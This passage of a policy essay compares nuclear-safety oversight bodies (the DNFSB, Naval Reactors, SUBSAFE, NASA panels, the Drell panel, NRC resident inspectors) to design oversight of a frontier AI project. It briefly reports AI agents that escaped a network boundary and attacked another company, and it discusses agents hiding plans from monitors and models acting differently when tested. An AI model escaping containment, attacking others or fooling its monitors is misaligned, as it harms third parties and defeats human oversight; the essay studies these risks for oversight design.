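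At Pantex, the Board's staff wanted to review the electrical testers that technicians use while assembling and taking apart nuclear explosives. A faulty tester could send electricity into a weapon. The staff asked for 33 documents and held two meetings with site and laboratory personnel. On March 11 the NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review fell within the Board's jurisdiction.

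Lee told Congress on July 10 that these were the most significant access problems in the Board's history. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reports that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months and that the Board still could not complete the Pantex review. The Board then stopped posting its weekly and monthly site reports while it worked with the department on how to review documents for sensitive information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. As a result, the public lost much of its routine information about the sites.

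News coverage of the restrictions in Nevada continued into late November. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*, reported that the Board had been unable to see, among other things, unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases.

### The department's reasons and the Board's reply

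Two senior officials, James McConnell of the NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's cleanup office, set out the department's position in a memorandum to site managers on March 10, 2026. They pointed out that the Board is an adviser and cannot direct operations. They wrote that the department has wider duties than the Board, including security and protecting confidential advice to the president and the Secretary. They also said that some field offices had complained that the Board's requests exceeded its authority.

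McConnell and Sosson told managers not to give the Board draft standards or other deliberative information, on the grounds that the Board may examine only standards in force. They also reminded managers that the law excludes weapon safety from the Board's oversight and that not every building at a weapons site is a defense nuclear facility. Anyone unsure about a request was to withhold the information, tell the Board that the request needed internal review, and refer the request to headquarters and the lawyers, who were given no deadline to answer.

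The DNFSB replied that the law entitles it to whatever access "the Board considers necessary". It argued that the two permitted grounds for refusal apply to individuals who lack clearance or a need for the information, and do not let the department overrule the Board about its own work. It noted that Congress had already dealt with deliberative information in 2019. It also accused the two officials of quoting the exclusion for weapon safety but omitting the next sentence, which gives the Board access to the weapons information it needs.

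The department is right that the Board cannot give orders and that its jurisdiction has limits, but the Board has the stronger argument on access. Its case is clearest on drafts, because Congress changed the law specifically in response to the department's earlier refusals. The rule that a person must need the information for their duties is less clear, because Congress did not say who decides when the two sides disagree about what those duties are. The Board's acting general counsel raised these objections with the department's and the NNSA's lawyers on March 18 and asked for a meeting. Six weeks later, the lawyers had neither replied nor scheduled a meeting.

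The Board could in principle issue a subpoena, but Lee did not threaten one in her January report or her April letter, perhaps partly because of her position.

### A five-member board with one member

The Board had two members by July 1, 2025, one short of a quorum. Summers left in October, and Patricia Lee was still the only member in the summer of 2026.

Without a quorum, the Board cannot vote to issue a formal recommendation. Congress had passed a fallback for this in December 2022. For up to one year after the Board loses its quorum, the chair may exercise the Board's powers in consultation with another member. To make recommendations or open investigations, the chair must first notify Congress, wait 30 days and get another member's agreement.

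Lee has no other member to consult. The one-year period has also expired, since it began no later than July 2025. Counsel Stack's *Establishment*, a copy of this part of the statute that covers amendments up to mid-2026, lists no amendments after the one that added the fallback in 2022.

Without a quorum, a single Board member may still hold hearings, and the staff can keep reviewing documents, visiting sites and writing to the department under powers the Board has delegated to them. The Board's power to issue subpoenas is less certain, because the chair or a member designated by the chair must sign them, and Lee signed her January and April letters simply as a Board member. Some career officials at the department have used the missing quorum as a reason not to respond. The Board answered that the Secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the Board has.

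Congress tried to prevent vacancies too. A member whose term has ended may stay on if the Board would otherwise lose its quorum. This helps keep a third member but not a second, because a two-member Board already lacks a quorum. When a term ends, the president has 180 days to nominate a successor or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, with further reports every 90 days. A president who sends the reports can leave the seat empty indefinitely. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a text by anti-nuclear campaigners reposted on nuclear-news, blames recent administrations of both parties for the vacancies.

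### What to copy for an AI project

An AI overseer should have the Board's right to a written answer to its recommendations. If its experts recommended keeping a new model off the internet, the project's director would have to accept the recommendation or explain the refusal in writing, and the explanation would go to Congress. In a secret project, the explanation would have to go directly to cleared members, since the Board's rules on publication do not apply to classified material. The deadlines would also have to be much shorter, because in 17 months a project could train a model, use it to help build the next one and retire it.

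The Board's right to see draft rules is also worth copying. An AI overseer that saw only rules already in force might not learn that the project had relaxed a limit on its agents until they were running under the new limit. The power to demand classified reports and the ban on financial ties to the builder would carry over with little change.

Congress defined the Board's jurisdiction by facility, which allowed officials in Nevada to black out parts of a report according to which building they concerned. An AI overseer's jurisdiction would need a different basis, because a model can move between a classified data center and a contractor's computers in hours. An AI law should give the overseer authority over the model, its copies and its successors wherever they run. It should also bind contractors directly, so that the overseer's access does not depend on the wording of their contracts.

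The clause promising "prompt and unfettered access" failed most clearly in practice. Congress strengthened the law on access in 2019, but by 2026 the Board had less access than before. The law did not define "prompt" as a number of days, so officials could block a review by not replying, and nobody had to record a denial. Congress also did not name anyone to settle disagreements over jurisdiction quickly while the Board kept its access.

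An AI law could treat the overseer's request as granted unless the project refused it in writing within, say, two working days. It could also require the project to keep access open while a judge with a security clearance decided any dispute. For logs and test results, the overseer should have its own read-only accounts that the project's managers could not close by themselves. Otherwise the managers could cut off access, as those in Nevada did with their databases, and the overseer might not know until it next tried to log in.

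## Naval Reactors and technical authority inside a program

The reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers are outside the Safety Board's jurisdiction, and the NRC does not license them. The organization that designs them also writes their safety rules, inspects the work and examines the crews. It regulates itself, as the old AEC did, yet the Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident. This is the best evidence for people who think a government AI project could police itself.

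### One director for two departments

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, in 1948. The Navy designed and operated the ships, but the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for nuclear research, so Rickover arranged to hold authority in both organizations. His successors have kept this dual role, and the director now runs one office in the Navy and another in the Energy Department.

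When Rickover retired in 1982, after more than 33 years in charge, President Reagan wrote this arrangement into Executive Order 12344. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) requires a director with a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, who may be an officer or a civilian. The Secretaries of Energy and the Navy appoint the director to an eight-year term, with the president's approval, and can end or extend the term only if both agree.

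Congress wrote the order's provisions into law in 1984 and again in 1999. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, they remain in force until another law changes them, so a president could not undo them by signing a new order. The director reports to the Energy Secretary through the head of the NNSA, but can also go to the Secretary directly.

The director is responsible for the whole life of a reactor, from research and design through construction, operation and repair to disposal. No other organization takes over a reactor partway through its life, so the designers can't pass problems on. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), headquarters engineers make all major technical decisions and set the standards for the laboratories, shipyards and suppliers.

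*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, given to the House Science Committee in October 2003, describes how Bowman ran the program as its director. Headquarters had only about 380 people, and about 50 of them reported directly to him. These included representatives stationed at shipyards, laboratories and major suppliers, so a shipyard manager could not soften bad news before it reached him. Bowman received a copy of every recommended action before it went out, a practice Rickover began in 1949. Every headquarters office with a stake in a decision had to record its agreement or dissent, and Bowman heard both sides of a dispute before he decided.

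Like Rickover, Bowman interviewed every officer who wanted to join the program and made the final choice himself. Officers must later pass an exam at headquarters to qualify as engineering officers, and must complete a course there before commanding a nuclear-powered ship. Captains belong to the fleet but also report to the director on the condition of their reactors.

### A record the program keeps itself

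By the end of 2024, the program's ships had traveled more than 177 million miles on nuclear power, and its reactors had run for a combined total of more than 7,600 years. The American Nuclear Society article *Access anywhere, anytime* has since put the distance at more than 179 million miles.

If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, a record of no accidents in N reactor-years rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate higher than about 3/N. For the Navy's 7,600 accident-free reactor-years, that limit is about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, or one every 26 years across the 97 reactors it had running at the end of 2024. The true rate may well be much lower, but the evidence for that has to come from the engineering.

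The record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The Navy has lost two nuclear-powered submarines, USS *Thresher* in 1963 and USS *Scorpion* in 1968, and doesn't count either loss as a reactor accident.

The program compiles most of the evidence about its own safety. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the ships and their bases released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore in 2025, as in every year since 1971. That is less than the natural radioactivity in a submarine's volume of harbor water. The Navy took about 1,300 sediment samples from 11 harbor areas and detected no cobalt-60, the main long-lived contaminant in the reactors' cooling water. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender all work for the program, and its director,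 Admiral Bill Houston, approved their report. He also approved the program's account of its workers' health and safety, *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026).

Outsiders have checked some of the environmental results. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveyed the harbors and reached the same conclusions as the Navy, but its most recent reports date from 2005. The EPA also limits the program's radioactive emissions into the air. Some states do their own monitoring, which the Navy encourages. An Energy Department laboratory checks samples from each harbor at least once a year, though the program partly belongs to that department.

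Nobody outside the program has similar authority over the reactors themselves. The NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards have reviewed designs for new classes of naval reactor, but only as advisers. The NRC's guidelines on releases from power plants do not apply to the ships, and the program cites them only for comparison. Congress can question the director, as a Senate subcommittee could in May 2025 when he presented his budget request (Houston, 2025).

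### SUBSAFE and the three votes

*Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the sinking. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found that 14 percent were substandard, which suggested that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

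At least one joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes. The reactor's shutdown contributed to the crew's deaths, though the reactor did not cause the flooding. The shipyard had found signs of a widespread defect before the dive but had limited further inspection because of the schedule.

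The Navy created its submarine certification program, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the USS Thresher sank in April 1963. The program's only purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure it can get back to the surface if water gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE staff certify a submarine using "objective quality evidence", which means signed records of the materials, welds and tests, kept for the life of the ship. They do not accept work that lacks a record, even if it was done well.

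Three offices in the Naval Sea Systems Command share the decision to certify. The program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. The technical authority owns the technical requirements and must approve any departure from them. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office runs SUBSAFE and audits the organizations that do the work.

Before a new submarine can begin sea trials, its program manager presents the evidence to the executive in charge of submarine programs, with representatives of the other two offices in the room. Both offices must agree, and any participant can stop the process until a problem is resolved. After the trials, the Navy reviews the submarine again before allowing unrestricted operations.

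The program manager therefore cannot grant a waiver, which is a formal decision to proceed even though the submarine does not meet a requirement. Only the technical authority can grant one, after discussing it with the other two offices. A manager who is behind schedule and wants a waiver has to persuade people who are not responsible for delivering the submarine on time.

Even so, all three offices belong to the same command. In 2003 the safety office and the technical authority's representative worked in the same directorate, whose head certified submarines after major maintenance. The executive who signs for new submarines is also responsible for delivering them. SUBSAFE keeps the decision inside the Navy but requires several people to agree.

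SUBSAFE has a good record. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost only *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarines also improved in other ways over those decades, so SUBSAFE does not account for the whole drop in losses.

Its discipline also slipped. In the mid-1980s, Navy reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy did not set up the separate safety office until 1985, 22 years after *Thresher* sank. The Navy's own staff noticed the decline and acted on it, which counts in favor of internal control, although the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 was a sharp reminder of the danger.

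### What the Columbia board recommended

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's organization had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

The shuttle program controlled its own schedule, costs, safety, technical requirements and waivers. It listed 4,222 hazards in its most serious category, which covered failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. When engineers asked for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing during the flight, managers refused, and the engineers had to prove without them that the shuttle was in danger.

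After *Challenger*, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety and independence from the programs. NASA created the office but never gave it that authority, and safety staff at the field centers still got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. During *Columbia*'s last flight, safety staff attended the main meetings but were largely silent.

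The board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that verifies Air Force launches. It recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority for the shuttle. This office would write the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and only it could grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted headquarters to command and fund the shuttle's safety staff.

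The board knew the Navy's program well, perhaps too well to judge it as an outsider would. The Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* lists six people from the naval nuclear program who worked for the board, including its executive secretary. But NASA was interested in the Navy's methods before the board existed. It had begun studying SUBSAFE in August 2002, six months before the accident, according to its *NNBE Progress Report* (2003).

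Admiral Bowman gave the same House committee a different explanation of why Naval Reactors worked. He said safety was "mainstreamed", meaning every engineer was responsible for it, and warned against a segregated safety department that tries to impose its oversight on everyone else. But he kept a small group of full-time safety analysts, partly to check that the rest of his staff had not begun to accept threats to safety as normal.

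The board and Bowman were describing different parts of the same organization. A manager building a submarine cannot overrule Naval Reactors on the reactor, so to that manager it is an independent technical authority. But within the reactor program, one director is responsible for design, money and safety. SUBSAFE divides these powers among three offices. An AI project copying the Navy would have to choose between the two arrangements, and the Naval Reactors one depends far more on who the director is.

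### What NASA built and then changed

NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to provide independent technical analysis. In early 2005 it set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, who gave named experts formal authority over particular technical areas, as the Navy does. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that April, soon moved the authority to the engineering departments at NASA's field centers, which already employed many of the engineers. The department heads answered to the center directors rather than to program managers, and could appeal as far as the administrator.

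In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because they were still worried that foam could break off the external tank and damage the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight ended safely. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station in an emergency. Unlike the engineers who worried about *Columbia*, they had taken their objection to the top of the agency. But they could not block the launch, whereas a SUBSAFE office could have blocked a submarine's certification.

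### What a frontier AI project could copy

Congress could write much of the Navy's structure into the law creating an AI project. The law could require a technically qualified director with a long term, whom no single cabinet secretary could remove. It could require the project to place headquarters staff at contractors' sites and to record every dissent. It could also bar anyone responsible for the schedule from granting waivers.

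SUBSAFE's narrow purpose may be especially useful for a frontier AI project. Nobody knows how to certify that a frontier model will behave well in every situation. A project could more easily certify that staff can shut a model down, that monitors record what its agents do, and that it cannot reach outside networks. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped through a boundary of this last kind. These guarantees are close to SUBSAFE's two aims of keeping water out of the submarine and getting it back to the surface. The signed records would show who changed a permission, which tests the staff ran and whether the last shutdown drill worked.

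Other features would be harder to reproduce, such as the maturity of today's naval reactor technology. But the technology was not mature when Rickover began. His team sent a nuclear submarine to sea less than seven years after founding the program, during the Cold War, and had to develop new materials and components to do it. The Navy's example therefore does not show that careful internal control must be slow or wait until a technology is mature.

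Rickover had settled physics to work from. His engineers built full-size prototypes, tried two kinds of reactor at sea and kept the one that worked better. They could design a reactor that stays stable without quick action by the crew, and estimate what would happen if it failed. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will be able to do. A small prototype may lack the dangerous abilities of a larger version, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

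The Navy also had time to revise its rules. It changed the SUBSAFE criteria 37 times in the first 11 years, or about once every four months. An AI project's technical authority would have to rewrite its requirements much faster, with less experience of how the old ones had worked.

Naval Reactors serves one customer and trains that customer's operators. Several agencies would probably want a frontier model, each with its own ideas about what the model should be allowed to do. The project's researchers would also want it, to help build the next one. A technical authority that restricted the model would therefore slow its own colleagues' research as well as delay delivery to the agencies.

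The people who ran Naval Reactors also stayed for a long time. In 2003 Bowman's senior managers averaged more than 25 years in the program, and most of the headquarters staff had joined straight from college. An AI project would have to hire most of its experts from companies, and none of them would have decades of experience with its own systems. An eight-year term guaranteed by Congress would not ensure that the director was someone like Rickover.

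### Whether the Navy's record makes an overseer unnecessary

Bowman's warning about separate safety departments also applies to the overseer of an AI project. If engineers think safety is the overseer's job, they may do just enough to pass its tests and stop looking for problems the tests miss.

Like Naval Reactors, the nuclear weapons plants were secret and regulated themselves under the same parent agencies during the same arms race, but their results were far worse. NASA reputedly once had the finest system-safety programs in the world, and it later lost two shuttles. Judging self-regulation by Naval Reactors alone means choosing the case that turned out well. A president starting an AI project would not know in advance which of these organizations it would resemble.

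The project would not have a long safety record, either. If it completed 12 major training runs without a serious accident, that would still be consistent, on the same statistical assumptions as before, with an accident in more than one run in five. The Navy has thousands of reactor-years of experience, but an AI project might have to make its most dangerous decisions in its first few years.

The Navy has other reasons to be careful. Its sailors live beside the reactors, so they would be among the first to suffer from an accident. It also needs permission to visit foreign harbors, and more than 50 countries and dependencies welcome its nuclear-powered ships partly because of their safety record. The first victims of an AI project might be far from its managers, as they were when OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

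Outsiders could also check an important part of the Navy's claims without seeing secrets, because radioactivity that leaks into a harbor settles in the mud, where the EPA or a state can measure it. A dangerous model leaves no such trace outside the building until it has done harm, so the overseer would need access to the project's records. A SUBSAFE-style technical authority could make those records much more useful, because the overseer could ask for every waiver, the evidence behind it, and the name of anyone who objected.

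## Outside technical review panels

An overseer with access to every record might still lack the expertise to interpret them. Many of the people who could judge a new kind of safety evidence work at universities or have retired, and few of them would take a full-time government job. A part-time panel lets them spend a few weeks or months answering a limited question. A standing agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is better suited to ongoing work, such as inspecting plants and checking that managers keep their promises.

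A panel's usefulness depends largely on choices that other people make before it first meets. If the program's head appoints the members, he can pick people unlikely to challenge him. Whoever writes the panel's question can leave out the awkward part. Members who see only briefing slides can judge only the program's account of itself, so they need the raw test results and a chance to question the people who ran the tests. If the report stays inside the program, managers can ignore it with little consequence. Even a published report may change nothing unless a named official has to respond to it.

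### The committee that doubted Fermi 1

In 1956, the AEC approved a fast breeder reactor in Michigan, later named Fermi 1, despite its advisers' reservations. Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, led the group of companies that wanted to build it on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool the reactor. In November 1955, a much smaller breeder in Idaho had partly melted during an experiment that went wrong in two seconds. Experiments there had also shown that under some conditions the chain reaction sped up as the core got hotter, and nobody had fully explained why.

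The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which the NRC dates to 1953, reviewed the plans. George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker describe the review in their history *Controlling the Atom*. On June 6, 1956, the committee wrote that it knew of no facts showing the reactor to be unsafe, but that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run at that site without endangering the public. The members doubted that the AEC's research would produce the missing information before the reactor was due to start in 1959 or 1960. They asked for a larger research program, and some wanted a full prototype at a remote site first.

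Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, later told AEC staff that he was about 95 percent confident the proposed experiments would settle the matter, while some other members were only 50 percent confident. The AEC's commissioners would have learned more from those numbers than from the letter's compromise wording. Brooks also argued that a prototype was valuable mainly for exposing surprises, which often came from "matters of apparently trivial detail". In October 1966, a loose metal plate inside Fermi 1 blocked the flow of sodium and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

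Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and let the commissioners decide how much risk the country should accept. But Cisler had already set the groundbreaking for August 8 and sent out invitations. On June 28, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend, although his agency had not yet decided whether to issue the permit.

Commissioner Thomas Murray read the committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee the next day, to support a request for more research money, and then told Senator Clinton Anderson about them. Anderson, who chaired the joint congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, demanded the letter. AEC officials replied that releasing advice still under review would harm their advisers' independence. They sent him the letter on the condition that his committee keep it confidential, and he returned it.

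The officials had a point, because experts may write less bluntly for the public than for a client. Harold Price, who ran the AEC's licensing division, said he had misread the letter himself until he discussed it with committee members. But secrecy meant that people living near the site would not have known about the experts' doubts if Murray had kept quiet. The AEC approved construction that summer.

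Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law. The law required the committee to review every application to build or operate a power or test reactor, and the AEC to publish the committee's reports, except for classified parts. The AEC still appointed the members and could reject their advice. An early report under the new law, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), dealt with a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1965) answered a question from the chairman of Anderson's old committee directly, within two weeks.

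### Three physicists and the nuclear stockpile

In May 1990, Energy Department officials told the Senate Armed Services Committee that several types of nuclear warhead had suffered from safety problems but that all were now safe. Testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this assurance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The House Armed Services Committee then asked three physicists for an independent review: Sidney Drell of Stanford, who chaired the panel; Charles Townes of Berkeley; and John Foster, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory.

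The three had long experience with secret work. The House Armed Services Committee let them organize the review and decide what they needed, and Energy Secretary James Watkins promised his department's full cooperation. In December they delivered the committee's public report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), along with a secret section on individual weapons.

A warhead contains ordinary explosives around a plutonium core, and a crash or fire might set them off. Designers had estimated the consequences with two-dimensional computer models. Three-dimensional models, which faster computers had recently made possible, showed that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater than anyone had thought. The panel also reported that only 52 percent of the stockpile had modern electrical safety systems and only 25 percent used explosives that are very hard to set off by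 accident. An earlier review had found that engineers identified ways in 1973 to make the weapons safer, but that modifications did not begin until 1984.

The Trident II submarine missile was the hardest case. Its W88 warheads surrounded a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate, and they used the more sensitive type of explosive. Officials had chosen this design in 1983 to preserve the missile's range with a full load of eight warheads. A safer explosive would have meant giving up one warhead, about 10 percent of the range or some explosive power. The panel described this tradeoff and asked for a national policy review, because it lacked the data to say how likely an accident was.

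Drell and his colleagues wanted those who claimed that a weapon was safe to have to prove it, rather than rely on a lack of evidence of danger. They also objected to the staffing of the existing safety committees. The military service that would use a weapon chaired the committees that reviewed it, and most members were its officers or civilian employees.

It is hard to say how much the panel itself changed. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the most worrying missile, the SRAM-A, off alert bombers in June 1990, six months before the report. In the mid-1990s the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, concluded in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, largely because the government had retired older weapons. The end of the Cold War probably had more to do with those retirements than the panel did. The W88 stayed in service with the explosive that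 the panel had questioned. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2002), members of a later stockpile panel that Foster chaired, wrote to the Senate about a "disturbing gap" between the government's actions and its policy of keeping the stockpile safe and reliable.

Congress received different advice from Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who studied warhead safety at the same time but answered a different question. Members who favored a ban on nuclear tests had asked him how much testing safer weapons would require. Von Hippel points out in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* that Kidder and the Drell panel largely agreed about the existing problems. But the panel wanted the laboratories to study radically safer designs "aggressively" and did not discuss what this would mean for arms control. Kidder thought such designs would require a very large number of tests and might not be worth the cost.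 Someone who read only one of these reports could easily have mistaken the policy choice of whether to pursue such designs for a technical finding.

### NASA's safety panel before and after *Columbia*

Congress chartered the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1967, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the launch pad. The panel advised NASA's administrator, who appointed its members. Before the *Columbia* accident, it warned that the shuttles would have safety problems unless their budget rose. NASA then removed five of the panel's nine members and two consultants. Dawn's *Dissenting aides were sacked by Nasa* (2003), relaying the New York Times, reported that some of those removed thought the agency wanted to suppress their criticism. Bernard Kauderer, a retired admiral on the panel, quit in protest. NASA replied that it had wanted younger and more skilled members. Whatever its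 motive, NASA was able to rewrite the panel's charter and replace most of the people who were criticizing it.

CBS News reported that after *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the accident board found that the panel had lacked influence, and senators complained that it had failed to spot potential danger. More authority would correct only the lack of influence.

All nine members and two consultants resigned that September. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003) quotes their chair, Shirley McCarty, as writing that this would give NASA and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel". But some members said NASA had not taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003). One of them, Art Zygielbaum, accused the agency of doing little to fix safety flaws on the International Space Station, according to a NASA Watch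 press roundup.

The resignations brought the panel more press attention, but they also let the administrator choose all the replacements. In November, NASA (2003) announced nine new members and a new charter. Congress made a more lasting change in 2005 by requiring the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to the administrator.

### JASON and the Secretary of Energy's board

JASON is a standing group of academics, many of them with security clearances, who study technical questions for the government. It began in 1960 with problems in physics, and by 2019 it had about 50 members and its subjects included AI (Gizmodo, 2019). The members choose new members, so an agency that dislikes their conclusions can't pack the group with friendlier experts, though it can stop paying them.

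In the spring of 2019, the Pentagon ended the contract through which the nonprofit MITRE Corporation managed the JASON advisory panel. The decision became public on April 9, when Representative Jim Cooper asked about it at a hearing (Aftergood 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). JASON was then working on or planning three studies for the National Nuclear Security Administration, on cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions and the aging of plutonium (Leone 2019, *Pentagon Cans JASON Even as Group Works Three Studies for NNSA*).

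The NNSA kept JASON going with an eight-month, $5 million contract, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). JASON survived because a second agency needed its work, but a panel that advised only one secret AI project would have no other client to fund it.

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board is a more familiar kind of panel, one that an agency head appoints for advice. *DOE Names New Members to Secretary of Energy Advisory Board* (Edwards, 2026) lists the 20 new members the department named in July 2026. They include executives from Chevron, Marathon, several other energy companies, the data center company QTS and the chipmaker Nvidia. Only one, the physicist Steve Koonin of Stanford's Hoover Institution, has a listed post at a university or research institute. The board meets quarterly and has only advisory duties.

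The members of Energy Secretary Chris Wright's advisory board may give him good advice about power supplies or construction. But several work for companies that might sell chips, buildings or electricity to a frontier AI project if the Energy Department ran one, and few have the background to judge whether a model is safe. Wright could still tell Congress that he had consulted an independent board.

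### Questions for an AI panel

Engineers on an AI project might defend a new system with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. They might argue, for example, that their agents are safe because a second model reads everything the agents do and alerts a person to anything suspicious. A panel could spend three months finding out whether this kind of argument is sound. Its members could ask whether agents could hide their plans from the monitor, whether anyone had tested the monitor against agents trying to fool it, and how often staff ignored its alerts. The panel's conclusion would apply to every later model defended in the same way.

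A panel would be too slow to decide whether a training run should continue overnight or whether to widen an agent's permissions this week. The Drell panel took about six months. If a similar panel had started work on July 20, 2026, when OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it would have reported in January 2027. Decisions like these need a permanent staff. The panel could help by listing the conditions under which a safety argument would no longer hold, such as a new model being able to tell when it is being tested. The staff could then check each model against the list.

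The law would also have to settle what happens if a panel finds, as the reactor committee did in 1956, that too little is known to judge whether a step is safe. The AEC let construction begin and left the open questions for the operating license. That was defensible because a reactor is harmless until it is fueled. But a model can be dangerous as soon as it is trained, or even during training, and the project's researchers would want to use it immediately. For the most dangerous steps, a finding of insufficient information should therefore count as a refusal until the project produces the evidence.

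### Finding experts without ties to the builders

Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or might want a job there. Many academics depend on the same companies for grants or access to models. The Drell panel faced a similar shortage of independent experts and proposed that Los Alamos and Livermore lead the technical reviews of each other's warheads, with no reviewer coming from the team that had developed the weapon. Rivals have their own reasons to find fault, but they also have the expertise to identify real problems.

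A single national AI project could make this impossible by absorbing all the rivals. The Drell panel urged the government to keep two fully independent design teams for a similar reason. An AI project could likewise keep a second team outside its chain of command, though this would cost money and give more people access to its secrets.

Retired laboratory scientists and JASON members could also serve on the panel, and many of them already have clearances. Computer security specialists and statisticians could judge much of the evidence without having built a frontier model. A few members with ties to the builders would still be useful if they declared those ties and most members had none. Foster had run Livermore, and his panel recommended more research on new warheads at the weapons laboratories. This doesn't show that he was biased, but readers knew his background and could take it into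 account.

Congress could appoint a pool of perhaps 30 experts, have them cleared in advance, and draw five for each question. The overseer would write the question, and the five could add to it if they thought it left something out. The panel should be able to see raw logs and have the project's staff rerun tests in front of it. Each report could have a public part and a secret annex, like Drell's, and record how confident each member was. The project's director would have to give the panel a written answer within 30 days, just as the director would for the overseer.

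## Resident inspectors compared with periodic audits

A panel that spends six months on one question can't also watch what a project does each day. For that, an overseer can use resident inspectors, who work at the site full time but answer to the overseer. It can also use periodic auditors, who visit on a schedule to examine records, systems and practices, then write a report. The NRC uses both, and its history shows how each can fail.

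### The NRC's residents

In the early 1970s, federal inspectors traveled to nuclear plants from five regional offices. They spent only about 25 percent of their time at the plants and the rest preparing for inspections and writing them up, according to *Is It Working* (1979), a review by what is now the Government Accountability Office. In June 1974 the AEC began a trial in which two inspectors lived near the four reactor sites they covered. The trial ended in October 1976, the NRC's commissioners adopted the idea in 1977, and 20 resident inspectors started work in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

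The program grew quickly after the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1979 the NRC had 40 residents on site, nine short of its goal, partly because it had sent staff to deal with the accident. It planned to have 157 at 86 sites a year later. By 1981 every operating plant had residents. The NRC's *Task II.J.2 Construction Inspection Program* describes a further step in the agency's post-accident action plan, putting residents at every construction site.

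In 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems listed in its own records. They sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. Employees can bring them safety concerns in person. A resident who finds something serious tells the plant's operators promptly and informs NRC managers, who decide whether to take enforcement action.

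Resident inspectors can move around the plant without an escort. Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations requires the plant to give them office space and, once they have met the site's security and radiation rules, "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to a regular employee's. It also forbids plant staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks them to.

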